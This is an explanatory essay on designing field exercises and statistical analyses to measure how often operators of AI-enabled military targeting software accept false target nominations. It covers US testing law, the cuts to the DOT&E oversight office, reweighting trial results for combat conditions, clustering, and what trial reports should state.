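Combat records rarely show what a rejected target was. Organisers of a field exercise can know this because they put most of the objects on the ground and can track them. They can also use the real software, a working headquarters and an opponent who fights back. Participants don't expect to die, and Rowland's comparison suggests that exercises can overstate performance severalfold, but a good exercise still comes closer to war than any other kind of trial.

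### Typical military users

American law already requires something similar for major weapons. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, as published by govinfo, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". Section 4171 requires such a test for major defence programmes. Under the version in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 307*, an assessment based only on computer models, simulation or programme documents doesn't count. A trial run entirely on simulators would therefore probably not qualify, even if the operators were typical military users.

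The word "typical" is open to argument, but it should rule out hand-picked crews. If a unit's operators accept 15% of false nominations on average and its best four accept 6%, a test with only those four would understate the unit's rate by more than half. Experts do have a place in testing. INTREC's *The Evaluation of Small Arms Effectiveness Criteria* (1975), a study for the Pentagon's research agency, reports that expert shots fired the weapons in engineering tests, which check a rifle against its technical specifications. Soldiers of varying skill took part in the tests of whether a rifle suited the Army.

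The law also bars a contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of a major programme, unless the Defense Department plans to use them in the same role in combat, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*. This makes sense for targeting software. If a unit's headquarters will normally have one company engineer during a war, a test with none would be as misleading as a test with six.

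It is harder to justify excluding volunteers, since some may be typical in every way that matters. But in a test that uses only volunteers, the participants select themselves, and they may like targeting software more than their colleagues do or know more about it. The West Point survey had the same problem, because fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

Soldiers who helped to develop the software aren't typical users. *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop* (Ratanaphruks, 2026) describes an Army method that brings soldiers into each development cycle to comment on the software. The Army used it to modernise its main artillery data system. Their comments probably improve the design, but those soldiers will have seen early versions and may know where the software fails. An operational test should use soldiers who weren't involved in development.

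### Testing policy in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on the same day in December, adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what a system does, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Rejecting a convincing false nomination is one example of that ability.

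The manual requires measures of the AI model such as precision, the share of its positive classifications that are correct, but it does not prescribe a false confirmation rate. If a model has a precision of 90%, one in ten of its nominations is false, but this figure doesn't show how many of those false nominations the operators accept. The manual also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a team that accepted everything on its screen could score very well.

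The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature. This gap is important because the military has added large language models to Maven, according to GZERO Media. The 2024 rules would cover an image classifier that labels a lorry as a missile launcher, but not a language model that summarises the evidence for the operator, even though a misleading summary could lead to the same mistaken strike.

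Some systems must also satisfy Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The manual requires test plans to meet the directive's requirements where they apply. The department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (September 2025), a guide to testing autonomous systems during development, lists the directive among the department's policies.

These rules depend partly on an independent office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to check the tests. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an air defence gun failed its tests. The armed services run most tests themselves, and DOT&E oversees them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and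 Evaluation* (2025), said some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

Sources agree that the Pentagon's testing-oversight office fell to 30 civilian posts but disagree about where it started. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported a cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. The table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. An August 2026 letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives a fall from 126 to 30 and omits the partial recovery to 45. That recovery was uneven. By January the cyber group had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare group had 5 of 19.

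The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also worried that the services could avoid some operational tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. According to the Office of Senator Warren, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route in February 2026. Former officials quoted by Defense One were less alarmed and thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

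A targeting exercise is most likely to lose someone outside the chain of command who asks how the unit was chosen and what happened to the awkward results. Congress has tried to restore some of this capacity through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job. In June 2026 the office was still comparing its workforce with its workload.

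### Lessons from identification exercises and rifle tests

The American armed forces have held exercises specifically on telling friend from foe, including joint combat identification evaluations in the 1990s and the later Bold Quest series. To estimate a false confirmation rate, the organisers of such an exercise need to count the times crews correctly held fire, a count that Goldsmith's recordings lacked.

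INTREC studied rifles but had to solve many of the same design problems. It drew on a large experiment at Fort Ord, California, in 1965 and 1966, in which the Army compared American and Soviet infantry weapons. Squads attacked and defended against pop-up targets arranged to resemble real enemy positions.

INTREC concluded that the squad was the right unit to test because neighbouring riflemen affect each other. Hot cartridge cases from one rifle can spoil the next man's aim, and one keen-sighted soldier's tracer rounds can lead the whole squad to a target the others had missed. Testing individuals would leave out these effects. A thorough test of squads already needed 300 to 1,000 people, and testing platoons instead would roughly double that number.

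For targeting software, the equivalent of a squad is the cell that works a shift together. One operator's doubts about a blurred image may put the others on guard, and one who clears the queue very quickly may make the rest feel slow. Moving up a level also takes far fewer extra people for a cell than it did for a squad. Adding the commander and the lawyer means two or three more people, and it would show how many of the operators' mistakes become approved strikes.

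In the Fort Ord experiment, results varied more between squads with the same weapon than between weapons. Careful selection of soldiers by aptitude and marksmanship didn't remove the differences between squads. With six squads for each mix of weapons, the experiment could barely distinguish the two main calibres, and not the weapons within the smaller calibre. Targeting cells may vary just as much, so a result from one excellent cell would be weak evidence of how others would perform.

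The choice of measure can also favour the wrong behaviour. Traditional rifle tests counted hits per round, which rewards slow, careful fire. INTREC preferred to count how many enemy targets a squad hit and how soon. The false confirmation rate has a similar weakness, because a cell could achieve an excellent rate by spending ten minutes on each nomination and letting half the queue expire. An exercise should therefore report expired nominations and missed targets alongside the false confirmation rate.

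If the organisers of an exercise dig in their targets carelessly, soldiers can see where the enemy will appear. INTREC recommended digging by hand and carrying the soil away in sandbags. The vegetation also has to stay the same, since later squads would have an easier task if earlier ones had shot it away. In a targeting exercise, fresh tyre tracks leading to every decoy would give away the decoys. The organisers could also drive vehicles to empty sites, and photograph the area from the air before each unit arrives.

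### A workable design

The design below combines methods from several sources and adds some that are common in other kinds of research. The combination is a proposal, not an established military procedure. It assumes a cell with four operators on duty, and its numbers are only examples.

The organisers begin with a list of all the units due to receive the software in the next year or two and draw some at random. DOT&E's guidance asks for typical operators, and INTREC's findings support testing the whole cell, but the random draw is an addition borrowed from survey research. Each cell should take part as it is, with its weaker members and vacant posts. If a commander refuses, the organisers record the reason and draw another unit. They also need high-level authority, because sick leave, courses and transfers will take people away. For a six-month test, INTREC advised training at least a third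 more soldiers than necessary. A two- or three-week test would need fewer spares, but the organisers should choose those in advance too, or the unit may replace a sick novice with its best analyst.

Each cell then goes through two periods on the same software:

| | Sleep | Nominations per hour | Opposing force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, slow half | Normal | 20 | Scripted |
| Baseline, fast half | Normal | 80 | Scripted |
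| Three-day rotation | Short and broken | 80 on average, in bursts | Free play |

Comparing the two halves of the baseline shows how much a faster flow matters when people are rested. Half the cells do the baseline first, and the others do the rotation first and return for the baseline after a week's rest. Without this swap, practice could hide the effect of fatigue, as it may have done in the Dutch virtual-reality test.

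Field exercises have to address INTREC's warnings about reusing people. In a series of Army tests between 1965 and 1970, soldiers who switched between the M14 and M16 rifles scored better with the one they had trained on first. Organisers comparing new targeting software with an old method should therefore use different cells for each. The comparison between rested and tired operators avoids this problem because the software stays the same. Operators could still learn the terrain and the decoys, so the two periods need different areas and objects.

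The rotation lasts three days and nights. DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions*, an older guide for test agencies, requires a test to match the tempo expected in war, and the average of 80 an hour should come from the best available estimate of wartime rates. Sleep loss should come from the work itself. The cell keeps its own shift plan, but missile alarms interrupt the nights and the headquarters has to pack up and move at least once. This is more realistic than ordering people to stay awake, and it tests whether the unit's shift plan works. The drawback is that some cells will sleep more than others, so everyone wears a wrist monitor and the organisers report the hours slept. The organisers also have to keep stress within the limits set by research ethics.

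At 80 nominations an hour, a three-day exercise produces 5,760. If a tenth are false, the organisers need 576 false ones, far more than they could stage with real vehicles. The Department of Defense's manual recommends mixing live equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces, partly to test rare and dangerous conditions. In this exercise, 5% of the nominations could come from sensors watching real objects, which gives 288 live nominations, about 29 of them false. The rest would be recordings or simulations of the same kind of terrain, and operators should not be able to tell them from the live ones.

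The live nominations should come from the actual classifier wherever possible. Its natural mistakes are better test material than invented ones, because organisers may not guess what confuses it. The manual also requires independent test data that the developers never see. For the same reason, the software company shouldn't see the decoys beforehand.

Civilians, decoys and friendly vehicles share the area with the opposing force, and all of them carry position trackers. The clocks must agree closely, because a lorry travelling at 40 km/h covers almost 700 metres in a minute and a small timing error could match a nomination to the wrong vehicle. For each nomination, the organisers need to know what the object was when the sensor recorded it and what was at that spot when the operator decided. If a launcher has left and a family car has taken its place, the operator may have read the image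 correctly and still approved a strike on the car.

INTREC recommended checking such records against each other during a test, for instance by looking for hits on targets that were down at the time. Here the organisers would look for nominations with no tracked object nearby and for two vehicles recorded in the same place. Some gaps will remain, but they should be much smaller than those in Goldsmith's recordings from the National Training Center.

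During the rotation, the opposing force chooses its own movements, hiding places and decoys. It learns which objects the cell has struck, as a real enemy would, and can change its decoys overnight. DOT&E's guidance requires an adequate representation of the threat but does not spell out free play or overnight changes, which also make each rotation different. INTREC faced a smaller version of this trade-off when deciding whether pop-up targets should react to near misses, which was closer to combat, or drop after a fixed time, which was easier to repeat.

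Trials can keep both advantages by giving every cell a standard set of recorded nominations, scattered through the baseline and the rotation. The set has two matched versions, used in varying order, so that no one sees the same image twice. Results on the standard set show how the operators changed, while results on the live nominations also reflect what the opposing force did. If a tired cell accepts 15% of false nominations in the standard set and 40% of the live ones, the opposing force's deceptions are probably a bigger problem than fatigue.

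Halfway through each part of the exercise, the rules of engagement change. Half of the cells begin with strict rules and the others with permissive ones, so the permissive rules don't always apply when participants are most tired. The new rules should arrive as an ordinary written order, because a real unit has to notice and apply such a change while it is busy. Operators first record whether the machine has identified the object correctly, then decide whether to strike. After that, the commander and lawyer make their own decisions, which fits DOT&E's call for end-to-end testing.

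After the exercise, computers can score most decisions by matching them to the tracking record. A panel that doesn't know the test condition scores the disputed ones. It sees the image, the tracking data and a statement of what counted as a lawful target, but not the time, the unit or the rules in force. Medical researchers often use blind scoring like this to prevent bias. Here, an officer who knew that a crew was exhausted might excuse its mistake or blame the tracker, but judge a rested crew more strictly.

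A full rehearsal with a spare unit should come before the field exercise. The Fort Ord team used exploratory squads to check that its targets appeared in a believable order and that the instruments worked. In a targeting exercise, a rehearsal would also show whether operators can tell which nominations are simulated.

### Costs and objections

The most obvious objection to such exercises is their expense. The plan for the Fort Ord experiment called for 1,500 test subjects and support troops, three ranges and about $1.8 million in outside purchases, perhaps ten times that today. The experiment also competed with two other projects for the same people and facilities. Only two more operational tests of small arms took place in the nine years before INTREC's report.

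A targeting exercise needs fewer participants, since the cell that Probasco described had about 20 people. Most of the cost would come from the opposing force, the civilian role-players and the aircraft. The armed forces already pay for some of these in large training exercises, so a test could share one of those exercises. The software can also log decisions automatically, which the Fort Ord team couldn't have done with rifles. The exercise would still be expensive, and it makes sense only when the results could change a decision about using the system.

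Testing during a training exercise creates a conflict with commanders, who usually want to train their units and have little time to do it. When someone makes a mistake, a good trainer stops the action to correct it, but a tester lets the action continue. INTREC described "troop tests", in which units tried new weapons during normal exercises and observers gave their opinions. These tests uncovered problems with training and maintenance but seldom produced useful numbers.

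In return, the organisers can offer commanders a complete record of the unit's performance, including every mistake and what the operator was looking at. Few training exercises could give such detailed feedback. The unit gets the record only after the last scored period, and nobody tells the operators during those periods which nominations were false. Operators may therefore repeat an error for three days that a trainer would have corrected in an hour. Commanders who can't accept this delay should run a training exercise and not present its results as a test.

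Safety is easier to manage than in many weapons tests, because nobody needs live ammunition. The main danger is probably tired people driving vehicles. Organisers can deprive the operators of sleep while keeping drivers, pilots and safety staff on normal hours. They must also make sure that the system can't send an approved target to a real weapon. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that test safety rules should reflect how the risks of AI-enabled systems differ from those of traditional crewed ones. Here, that might mean fewer restrictions on where unmanned decoys can go and stricter checks on the software's connections.

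Units also develop habits that work only in exercises. Soldiers who visit the same training area every year learn where the enemy usually hides, and they may expect every quiet convoy to be a trick. INTREC wanted units that had used a test range kept apart from those that hadn't, and wanted training to take place away from the range. New terrain and decoys would help in trials of targeting cells. Analysts should also report the first day's results separately, because the first false nomination is likely to surprise people more than the twentieth. Even with these measures, operators will know they are in an exercise, so their error rate may be lower than it would be in combat.

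Secrecy limits who can check the work. Wartime rules of engagement and a classifier's weaknesses are sensitive, and an enemy would benefit from knowing which decoys succeeded. GAO reports that cuts to DOT&E's secure offices have made it harder for staff to oversee classified programmes. All of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, which says the law requires an unclassified version for Congress.

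An armed force could still publish the exercise's method, the number of cells, the hours slept and a range for the false confirmation rate without describing the decoys. Reviewers with security clearances could examine the rest. INTREC complained that many test reports contained only summaries and selected statistics, and that polished executive summaries had made the full reports worse. The organisers should preserve the complete data even if only a few people are allowed to see them, because answering later questions will often require details that nobody thought important at the time.

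Software may also change before anyone finishes the analysis. The Department of Defense's manual requires plans for further testing after a system enters service, including when the model or the environment changes. Testers can run an updated classifier on sensor data recorded during the exercise and compare its false nominations with the old version's. If the new version makes different mistakes, they can't reuse the operators' decisions, and a small group of operators would have to judge the new nominations, perhaps in a simulator.

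### Many simulations and a few field checks

The hardest problem with field exercises is that they allow few repetitions. An armed force might afford only a handful of rotations, while a precise estimate could require far more cells. In simulators, researchers can test many more people at a lower cost and change one thing at a time, such as the display or the share of false nominations. Isolating one change is difficult in the field, where an opposing force is moving around.

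Relying on simulators alone would be risky as well as legally doubtful. CNAS notes that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with its operational performance, and a simulator score could have the same weakness. But field tests aren't enough either. In the introduction to its 2024 annual report, DOT&E called realistic conditions the cornerstone of testing but argued that dedicated operational tests alone can't adequately cover the complexity of AI. It wanted testers to use data from a system's whole life.

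A sensible compromise is to run most trials in simulators and use field exercises to check the results, ideally with some cells doing both. Before going to the field, researchers record what the simulator predicts for each kind of object. Suppose it predicts that operators will accept 8% of civilian lorries, 14% of friendly vehicles and 30% of decoys, and the field rates are 12%, 21% and 70%. The simulator underestimated the rates by a factor of 1.5 for lorries and friendly vehicles and 2.3 for decoys. Researchers could still use it to compare displays for lorries and friendly vehicles, but would need better simulations or more time with a live opposing force to study decoys.

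Field checks should concentrate on conditions where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. A night move in bad weather, with half of the radios failing and an enemy who has learned from the previous day's strikes, would be a much better use of money than another rotation with rested operators and clear images. The extra rotation would add little because a simulator can reproduce those conditions fairly well. If the simulator's predictions are accurate in the harder conditions, there is more reason to trust them elsewhere.

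## Turning a trial result into an estimate for combat

A field exercise can reproduce wartime conditions well and still have the wrong mix of operators. Trials tend to use experienced, rested people, while a long campaign brings in replacements and leaves everyone short of sleep. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a review of American weapons testing, calls an operational test at best an adequate approximation of a "chaotic and uncontrollable environment". An analyst can correct for some of the difference between the trial and combat with arithmetic.

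### The reweighting formula

If a trial measured each type of operator separately, the estimate for combat is

R = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₖwₖ

R is the false confirmation rate in combat. Each r is the rate the trial measured for one type of operator in one condition, such as experienced operators who are tired. Each w is the share of false nominations in combat that those operators see in that condition, and the shares add up to one. If half of a unit's operators are novices but they work the quiet shift and see only a fifth of the false nominations, their weight is 0.2, not 0.5.

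*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives the example of researchers who run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the result in New York, where people are older. They measure the result in each age group, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population and add up the products. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. Demographers have done this calculation for a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when it is valid.

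Turning a trial result into an estimate for combat depends on two assumptions. The first, which statisticians call positivity, is that the trial tested every type of operator and condition that will occur in combat. The second is that nothing else that affects the error rate differs between the trial and combat, so a tired novice makes mistakes at the same rate in both. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) notes that analysts can check positivity against what they know of the study's design and the target population. The second assumption is harder to check because doing so requires data from combat.

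American weapons testers already use a form of reweighting. A National Research Council book describes how a missile's hit rate could be averaged across scenarios, weighted by how often each one occurs and by its military importance. An estimate of wrong attacks should use frequency alone, because with importance weights the result would no longer be the rate of wrong attacks. The book also mentions mission profiles, in which planners set out the scenarios they expect. These profiles are a reasonable source for the frequencies if the war resembles what the planners expected.

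### An example with a missing group

The numbers below are invented. The trial never tested tired novices, who will handle more than a third of the false nominations in combat.

| Type of operator | False confirmation rate | Share in trial | Share in combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, rested | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Experienced, tired | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Novice, rested | 12% | 20% | 15% |
| Novice, tired | Unknown | 0% | 35% |

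The trial's overall rate is 0.70 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.20 × 12% = 6.9%. With the combat shares, the three tested groups contribute 1.0 + 3.0 + 1.8 = 5.8 percentage points, and the tired novices add 0.35 times their unknown rate. The combat rate could therefore be anywhere from 5.8%, if the tired novices never accepted a false nomination, to 40.8%, if they accepted every one. Without further assumptions, the trial can't narrow that range, however many experienced operators it tests. If the unknown rate is 25%, the combat rate is 14.55%, about twice the trial's figure.

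Leaving out the missing group, tired novices, and rescaling the others gives 5.8/0.65, or 8.9%. This assumes that tired novices accept 8.9% of false nominations, even though rested novices accept 12%.

If we assume only that fatigue doesn't make novices better, their rate when tired is at least 12%, and the combat rate is at least 10.0%. A more precise estimate requires guessing how fatigue and inexperience combine. Fatigue added 5 points to the experienced operators' rate, which doubled it. Adding 5 points to the novices' rate would bring it to 17% and the combat rate to 11.75%, while doubling the novices' rate would bring it to 24% and the combat rate to 14.2%. The trial data fit both guesses equally well.

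Other tests might supply the missing rate. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) recommends combining data from several independent test events, and a training exercise may have included some tired novices. A simulation could also estimate the rate, but the National Research Council warns that a model adjusted to fit a few tested scenarios can predict very different ones worse than it did before. The council suggests testing the adjusted model on new scenarios without adjusting it again. In this example, the cheapest remedy is probably to test a few novices after keeping them awake all night.

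### When the groups are the wrong ones

Reweighting can also fail when the trial includes every group, if the trait that defines the groups is only a proxy for the one that affects performance. Suppose a trial groups operators by years of service, but recent practice with imagery is what prevents mistakes. Operators in the trial with ten years' service may have worked with imagery last month. In a war, the army recalls reservists who also have ten years' service but haven't looked at a satellite image since they left. The trial's error rate for ten-year veterans won't hold for these reservists.

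Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this point with an example in which language skill stands in for age. If New Yorkers differ from Angelenos in language skill because they differ in age, and age changes how people respond to a treatment, the result needs adjusting. If people in the two cities are the same age and New Yorkers learn the language earlier, the unadjusted result is right and reweighting would make it wrong. When nobody has recorded age, the data look the same in both cases, so deciding whether to adjust requires knowing why the cities differ.

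Another mistake is to reweight by something the software changes. Suppose operators make more false confirmations when they hurry, and a new display makes them hurry. An analyst who takes the weights from how fast units work with their old display will underestimate the false confirmation rate. The weights have to describe how fast people in combat would work with the new display.

Pearl and Bareinboim recommend drawing a diagram of the causes and marking each place where the new setting might differ. Leaving a place unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both settings. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim (2013) aims to determine from such a diagram whether two populations have enough in common for a result to carry over. In a diagram for targeting, fear of being killed would need a mark pointing directly at the operator's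 decision, and reweighting can't correct that difference.

According to Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", since an explicit assumption attracts criticism. Many trial reports do this. A warning that fatigue may affect the results can hardly be wrong. If the report instead states that its estimate assumes a 25% rate among tired novices, a critic can challenge that figure. One who thinks 40% is more likely can work out that the combat rate would then be 19.8%.

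### How much worse would combat have to be?

When the missing conditions can't be quantified, as is often the case, the analyst can ask how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the decision. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) recommends this kind of test because reweighting adjusts only for recorded differences. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a single number for how far outcomes in the new setting may depart from those in the trial. When the number is 1, there is no departure and the method gives one answer. As the number grows, the answer widens into a range, up to the worst case.

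A simpler version works for a false confirmation rate. The odds of an error are the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it, so a rate of 6.9% has odds of 0.069/0.931, or 0.074. If combat multiplies the odds by k, a trial rate of p becomes

kp / (1 − p + kp)

| Odds of error multiplied by | False confirmation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as the trial) | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 12.9% |
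| 3 | 18.2% |
| 5 | 27.0% |

If the highest acceptable rate is 10%, the odds need to rise only 1.5-fold for the system to fail. Several of the stress experiments produced changes of about this size. The threat of electric shock in the rifle simulator multiplied the odds of a wrong shot by 1.4, pellet fire in one police experiment by 1.7, and the tiring computer task before live firing by about 2. Those were shooting tasks, but they suggest that a 1.5-fold rise is plausible. A trial rate of 2% would be much safer because the odds would have to rise more than fivefold to reach the same limit.

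### Why a factor from rifle fire doesn't work

Multiplying the trial's error rate by Rowland's 7-to-10-fold loss of effectiveness in battle is a mistake, and it is easy to miss because the result can look plausible. With a factor of 8, for example, 6.9% becomes 55%.

Rowland's factor describes a loss of successes, however, and there is no reason to expect errors to grow by the same ratio. An operator succeeds with a false nomination by rejecting it. The operators in the trial rejected 93.1%, and dividing that by 8 gives 11.6%, so they would accept 88%. Multiplying their 6.9% error rate by 8 gives 55% instead. Multiplying the odds of error by 8 avoids this inconsistency, giving 37% whether the analyst starts from errors or successes, but it is no better as an estimate because the 8 still comes from rifle fire and not from checking nominations.

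Engineers who assess nuclear power stations also multiply error rates by factors, but their factors are designed for human error. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that multiplies a basic error probability by factors such as available time, stress and fitness for duty, which includes fatigue. When several factors are unfavourable, the product can exceed 1. The guidance then uses a different formula, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of error by those factors.

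Whaley and colleagues also warn against counting one influence twice. If a task takes longer because it is complex, the analyst should penalise either the complexity or the shortage of time, unless each is a problem in its own right. An analyst could easily make this mistake in an estimate for combat, because a missile alarm at night deprives operators of sleep, leaves them less time and frightens them. It is still unclear how best to combine such factors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for the formula in a newer method.

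The nuclear guidance also helps estimate how often an operator's mistake leads to a wrong attack. Suppose operators accept 14.55% of false nominations, and a commander tested separately accepts 20%. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.9% of false nominations passing both checks, which is right only if the commander's mistakes are independent of the operator's. Whaley and colleagues say errors tend to occur together when people form the same wrong picture from the same indications, or when a checker knows and trusts the person being checked. If the commander looks at the same screen as the operator and approves 80% of the operator's wrong acceptances, 11.6% of false nominations will pass both checks. A trial can measure that approval rate only by passing the operators' real mistakes on to the commander.

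### Why 2,000 decisions may count as 183

All these estimates also have sampling error, which trial reports can easily understate. Suppose the invented trial had 20 operators who each judged 100 false nominations. That makes 2,000 decisions, but a careless operator repeats many of the same mistakes, so one operator's hundredth decision adds less information than a new operator's first.

The usual correction is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives it, following the statistician Leslie Kish, as

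1 + (B − 1)ρ

where B is the number of decisions per operator and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between operators. With 100 decisions each and a ρ of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.10 = 10.9. The 2,000 decisions therefore carry about as much information as 183 independent ones, and the confidence interval is 3.3 times as wide (the square root of 10.9). For the trial's rate of 6.9%, an analyst who ignored the clustering would report an interval of 5.8% to 8.0%. The correct one is about 3% to 11%, so the trial hasn't ruled out a rate above 10% even for its own mix of operators.

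Crews make the problem worse, because people who work together share habits and talk to each other. The crew rows in the table are based on an assumed correlation of 0.10 between two decisions by the same person and 0.05 between two decisions by different members of the same crew.

| Design | Decisions | Equivalent independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate operators, 100 each | 2,000 | 183 |
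| 20 separate operators, 1,000 each | 20,000 | 198 |
| 40 separate operators, 50 each | 2,000 | 339 |
| 5 crews of four, 100 per person | 2,000 | 77 |
| 5 crews of four, 200 per person | 4,000 | 79 |
| 10 crews of four, 50 per person | 2,000 | 149 |

Doubling the number of crews nearly doubles the information, even when the total number of decisions stays the same, while doubling the number of decisions by the same five crews adds almost no information. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the limit that explains this pattern. With a ρ of 0.10, one operator can never provide more information than ten independent decisions, however long the session lasts.

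The value of ρ varies from task to task. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found almost no clustering in its data, which came from people comparing chatbot answers and rarely judging the same prompt twice. Analysts of a targeting trial can use clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data, instead of guessing it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the result ranges from the ordinary standard error, when scores within a cluster are unrelated, to the error from counting each cluster as one observation, when they are identical. With only five crews, though, the estimate of the correlation will be rough.

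Decisions about the same image are also correlated. If all 20 operators see the same 100 false nominations, one very convincing decoy can fool most of them, and the 2,000 decisions cover only 100 images. Giving different operators different images reduces this problem.

Clustering weakens estimates of an effect, such as the difference between two displays, less than estimates of a level, such as how often crews make errors. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains why with an agricultural example. Some fields are sunnier than others, and a mixed-effects model estimates the variation between fields separately from the variation between plots, so that a good field doesn't make a seed look better than it is. A trial in which every crew uses both displays can likewise separate differences between crews from the effect of the display.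 This helps less in estimating the level of error in combat, because the next crew to use the software may be as careless as the worst one in the trial.

Reweighting increases sampling error when it gives a small group more weight. In the trial, only two of the 20 operators were both experienced and tired. Their 200 decisions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. These two operators have little effect on the trial's average, but the combat estimate gives their group a weight of 30%, so the group could add anywhere from less than half a percentage point to about 10 points to that estimate.

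### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

Small samples also produce many null results, which people often take as evidence that a condition makes no difference. *Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System* (Levesque, Banko and Binsch, 2015) is a good example of how to avoid this mistake. It describes a simulation that tested a tool for marking a target so that its location appears in teammates' weapon sights. Eight Canadian infantrymen, working at desktop computers as one section, went through 64 randomised trials, half with the tool and half without. Four other soldiers played the enemy or civilians.

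The tool produced no statistically significant gain. In attacks where the enemy could hit them, the section took 15 casualties in the eight without the tool and 17 in the eight with it (p = 0.71). The tool also made no significant difference to how long each enemy survived after firing his first shot (p = 0.68).

The trial was too small to detect anything but a large change in casualties. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a software study, reports the minimum detectable effect for its own comparisons, meaning the smallest true effect that a design would detect four times out of five. For a comparison of two averages in a sample this small, that is roughly three times the standard error of the difference. The standard error here was about 0.26 casualties per attack, so the tool would have had to change casualties by about 0.8 per attack,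 or 40%, to be detected that often. If the tool had saved one soldier in every four attacks, the trial would probably not have detected it.

Levesque and colleagues therefore estimated how large an effect the trial could have missed. Their Bayesian analysis used the enemy survival times and assumed that the tool had some effect. They found an 87% chance that the effect was beneficial, and the most likely effect was a 20% reduction in survival time. The 95% interval for the ratio of survival time with the tool to survival time without it was 0.47 to 1.15, which is a 53% reduction to a 15% increase. (Their discussion gives the increase as 12%, which doesn't match.) The trial is compatible with the tool being very useful or slightly harmful, which readers couldn't tell from "no significant difference" alone.

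Even that interval is probably too narrow. The analysis seems to treat 160 survival times as independent, although several came from each mission and all came from the same section. A correlation of 0.2 between times within a mission would widen the interval to about 0.4 to 1.3, without accounting for differences between sections. Levesque and colleagues estimate that four times as much data would more than halve the interval's width. But if the extra data came from the same eight soldiers, it would mostly give a more precise estimate of how well the tool works for them. The researchers also regard the benefit as an upper bound, because the simulated tool had no sensor errors or network delays and players are less aware of their surroundings in a computer game than they would be on real ground.

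A trial of tired operators needs to be analyzed the same way. Suppose rested and tired groups both accept 10% of false nominations, and each group's decisions carry as much information as 183 independent decisions. The 95% interval for the effect of fatigue would run from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so fatigue could be raising the acceptance rate from 10% to about 16% without the trial detecting it.

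If testers assume that a system is acceptable unless the data prove otherwise, it will usually pass a small trial. The National Research Council prefers to start from the hypothesis that the system falls short of a minimum acceptable level, so that the evidence has to show that it meets that level. For a targeting system with a 10% limit, the whole confidence interval would have to lie below 10%. The invented trial's interval of 3% to 11% would narrowly fail that requirement. The Council also found that testers often ran tests with a one-in-five risk of passing a deficient system, usually because of limited resources, and argued that they should weigh that risk openly against the cost of more testing.

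### What a report should state

The National Research Council recommends a confidence interval for every estimate, and a separate one for each important scenario. A report on a targeting trial should state at least the following:

- **Who took part.** This means the number of operators and crews, how the organisers chose them, and how many belonged to each type. "Two thousand decisions" is not an answer.
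- **Which conditions the trial left out.** The report should estimate how common each of these will be in combat and say where the estimate comes from.
- **The interval.** It should allow for clustering by operator, crew and image. The range for untested conditions belongs beside it as a separate figure, because more data of the same kind won't shrink it.
- **Whether the claim is about a level or an effect.** A report that claims a level for combat should also give the assumptions behind it and how far the odds of error could rise before the conclusion changed.

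For the invented trial, the statement might read: "Twenty operators accepted 6.9% of false nominations (95% interval about 3% to 11%). Sixteen were experienced, and only two of those were tired. We tested no tired novices, who we expect will handle 35% of false nominations in war. If they accept 25% of those, the overall acceptance rate in combat will be about 15%. We do not claim that it will be below 10%."
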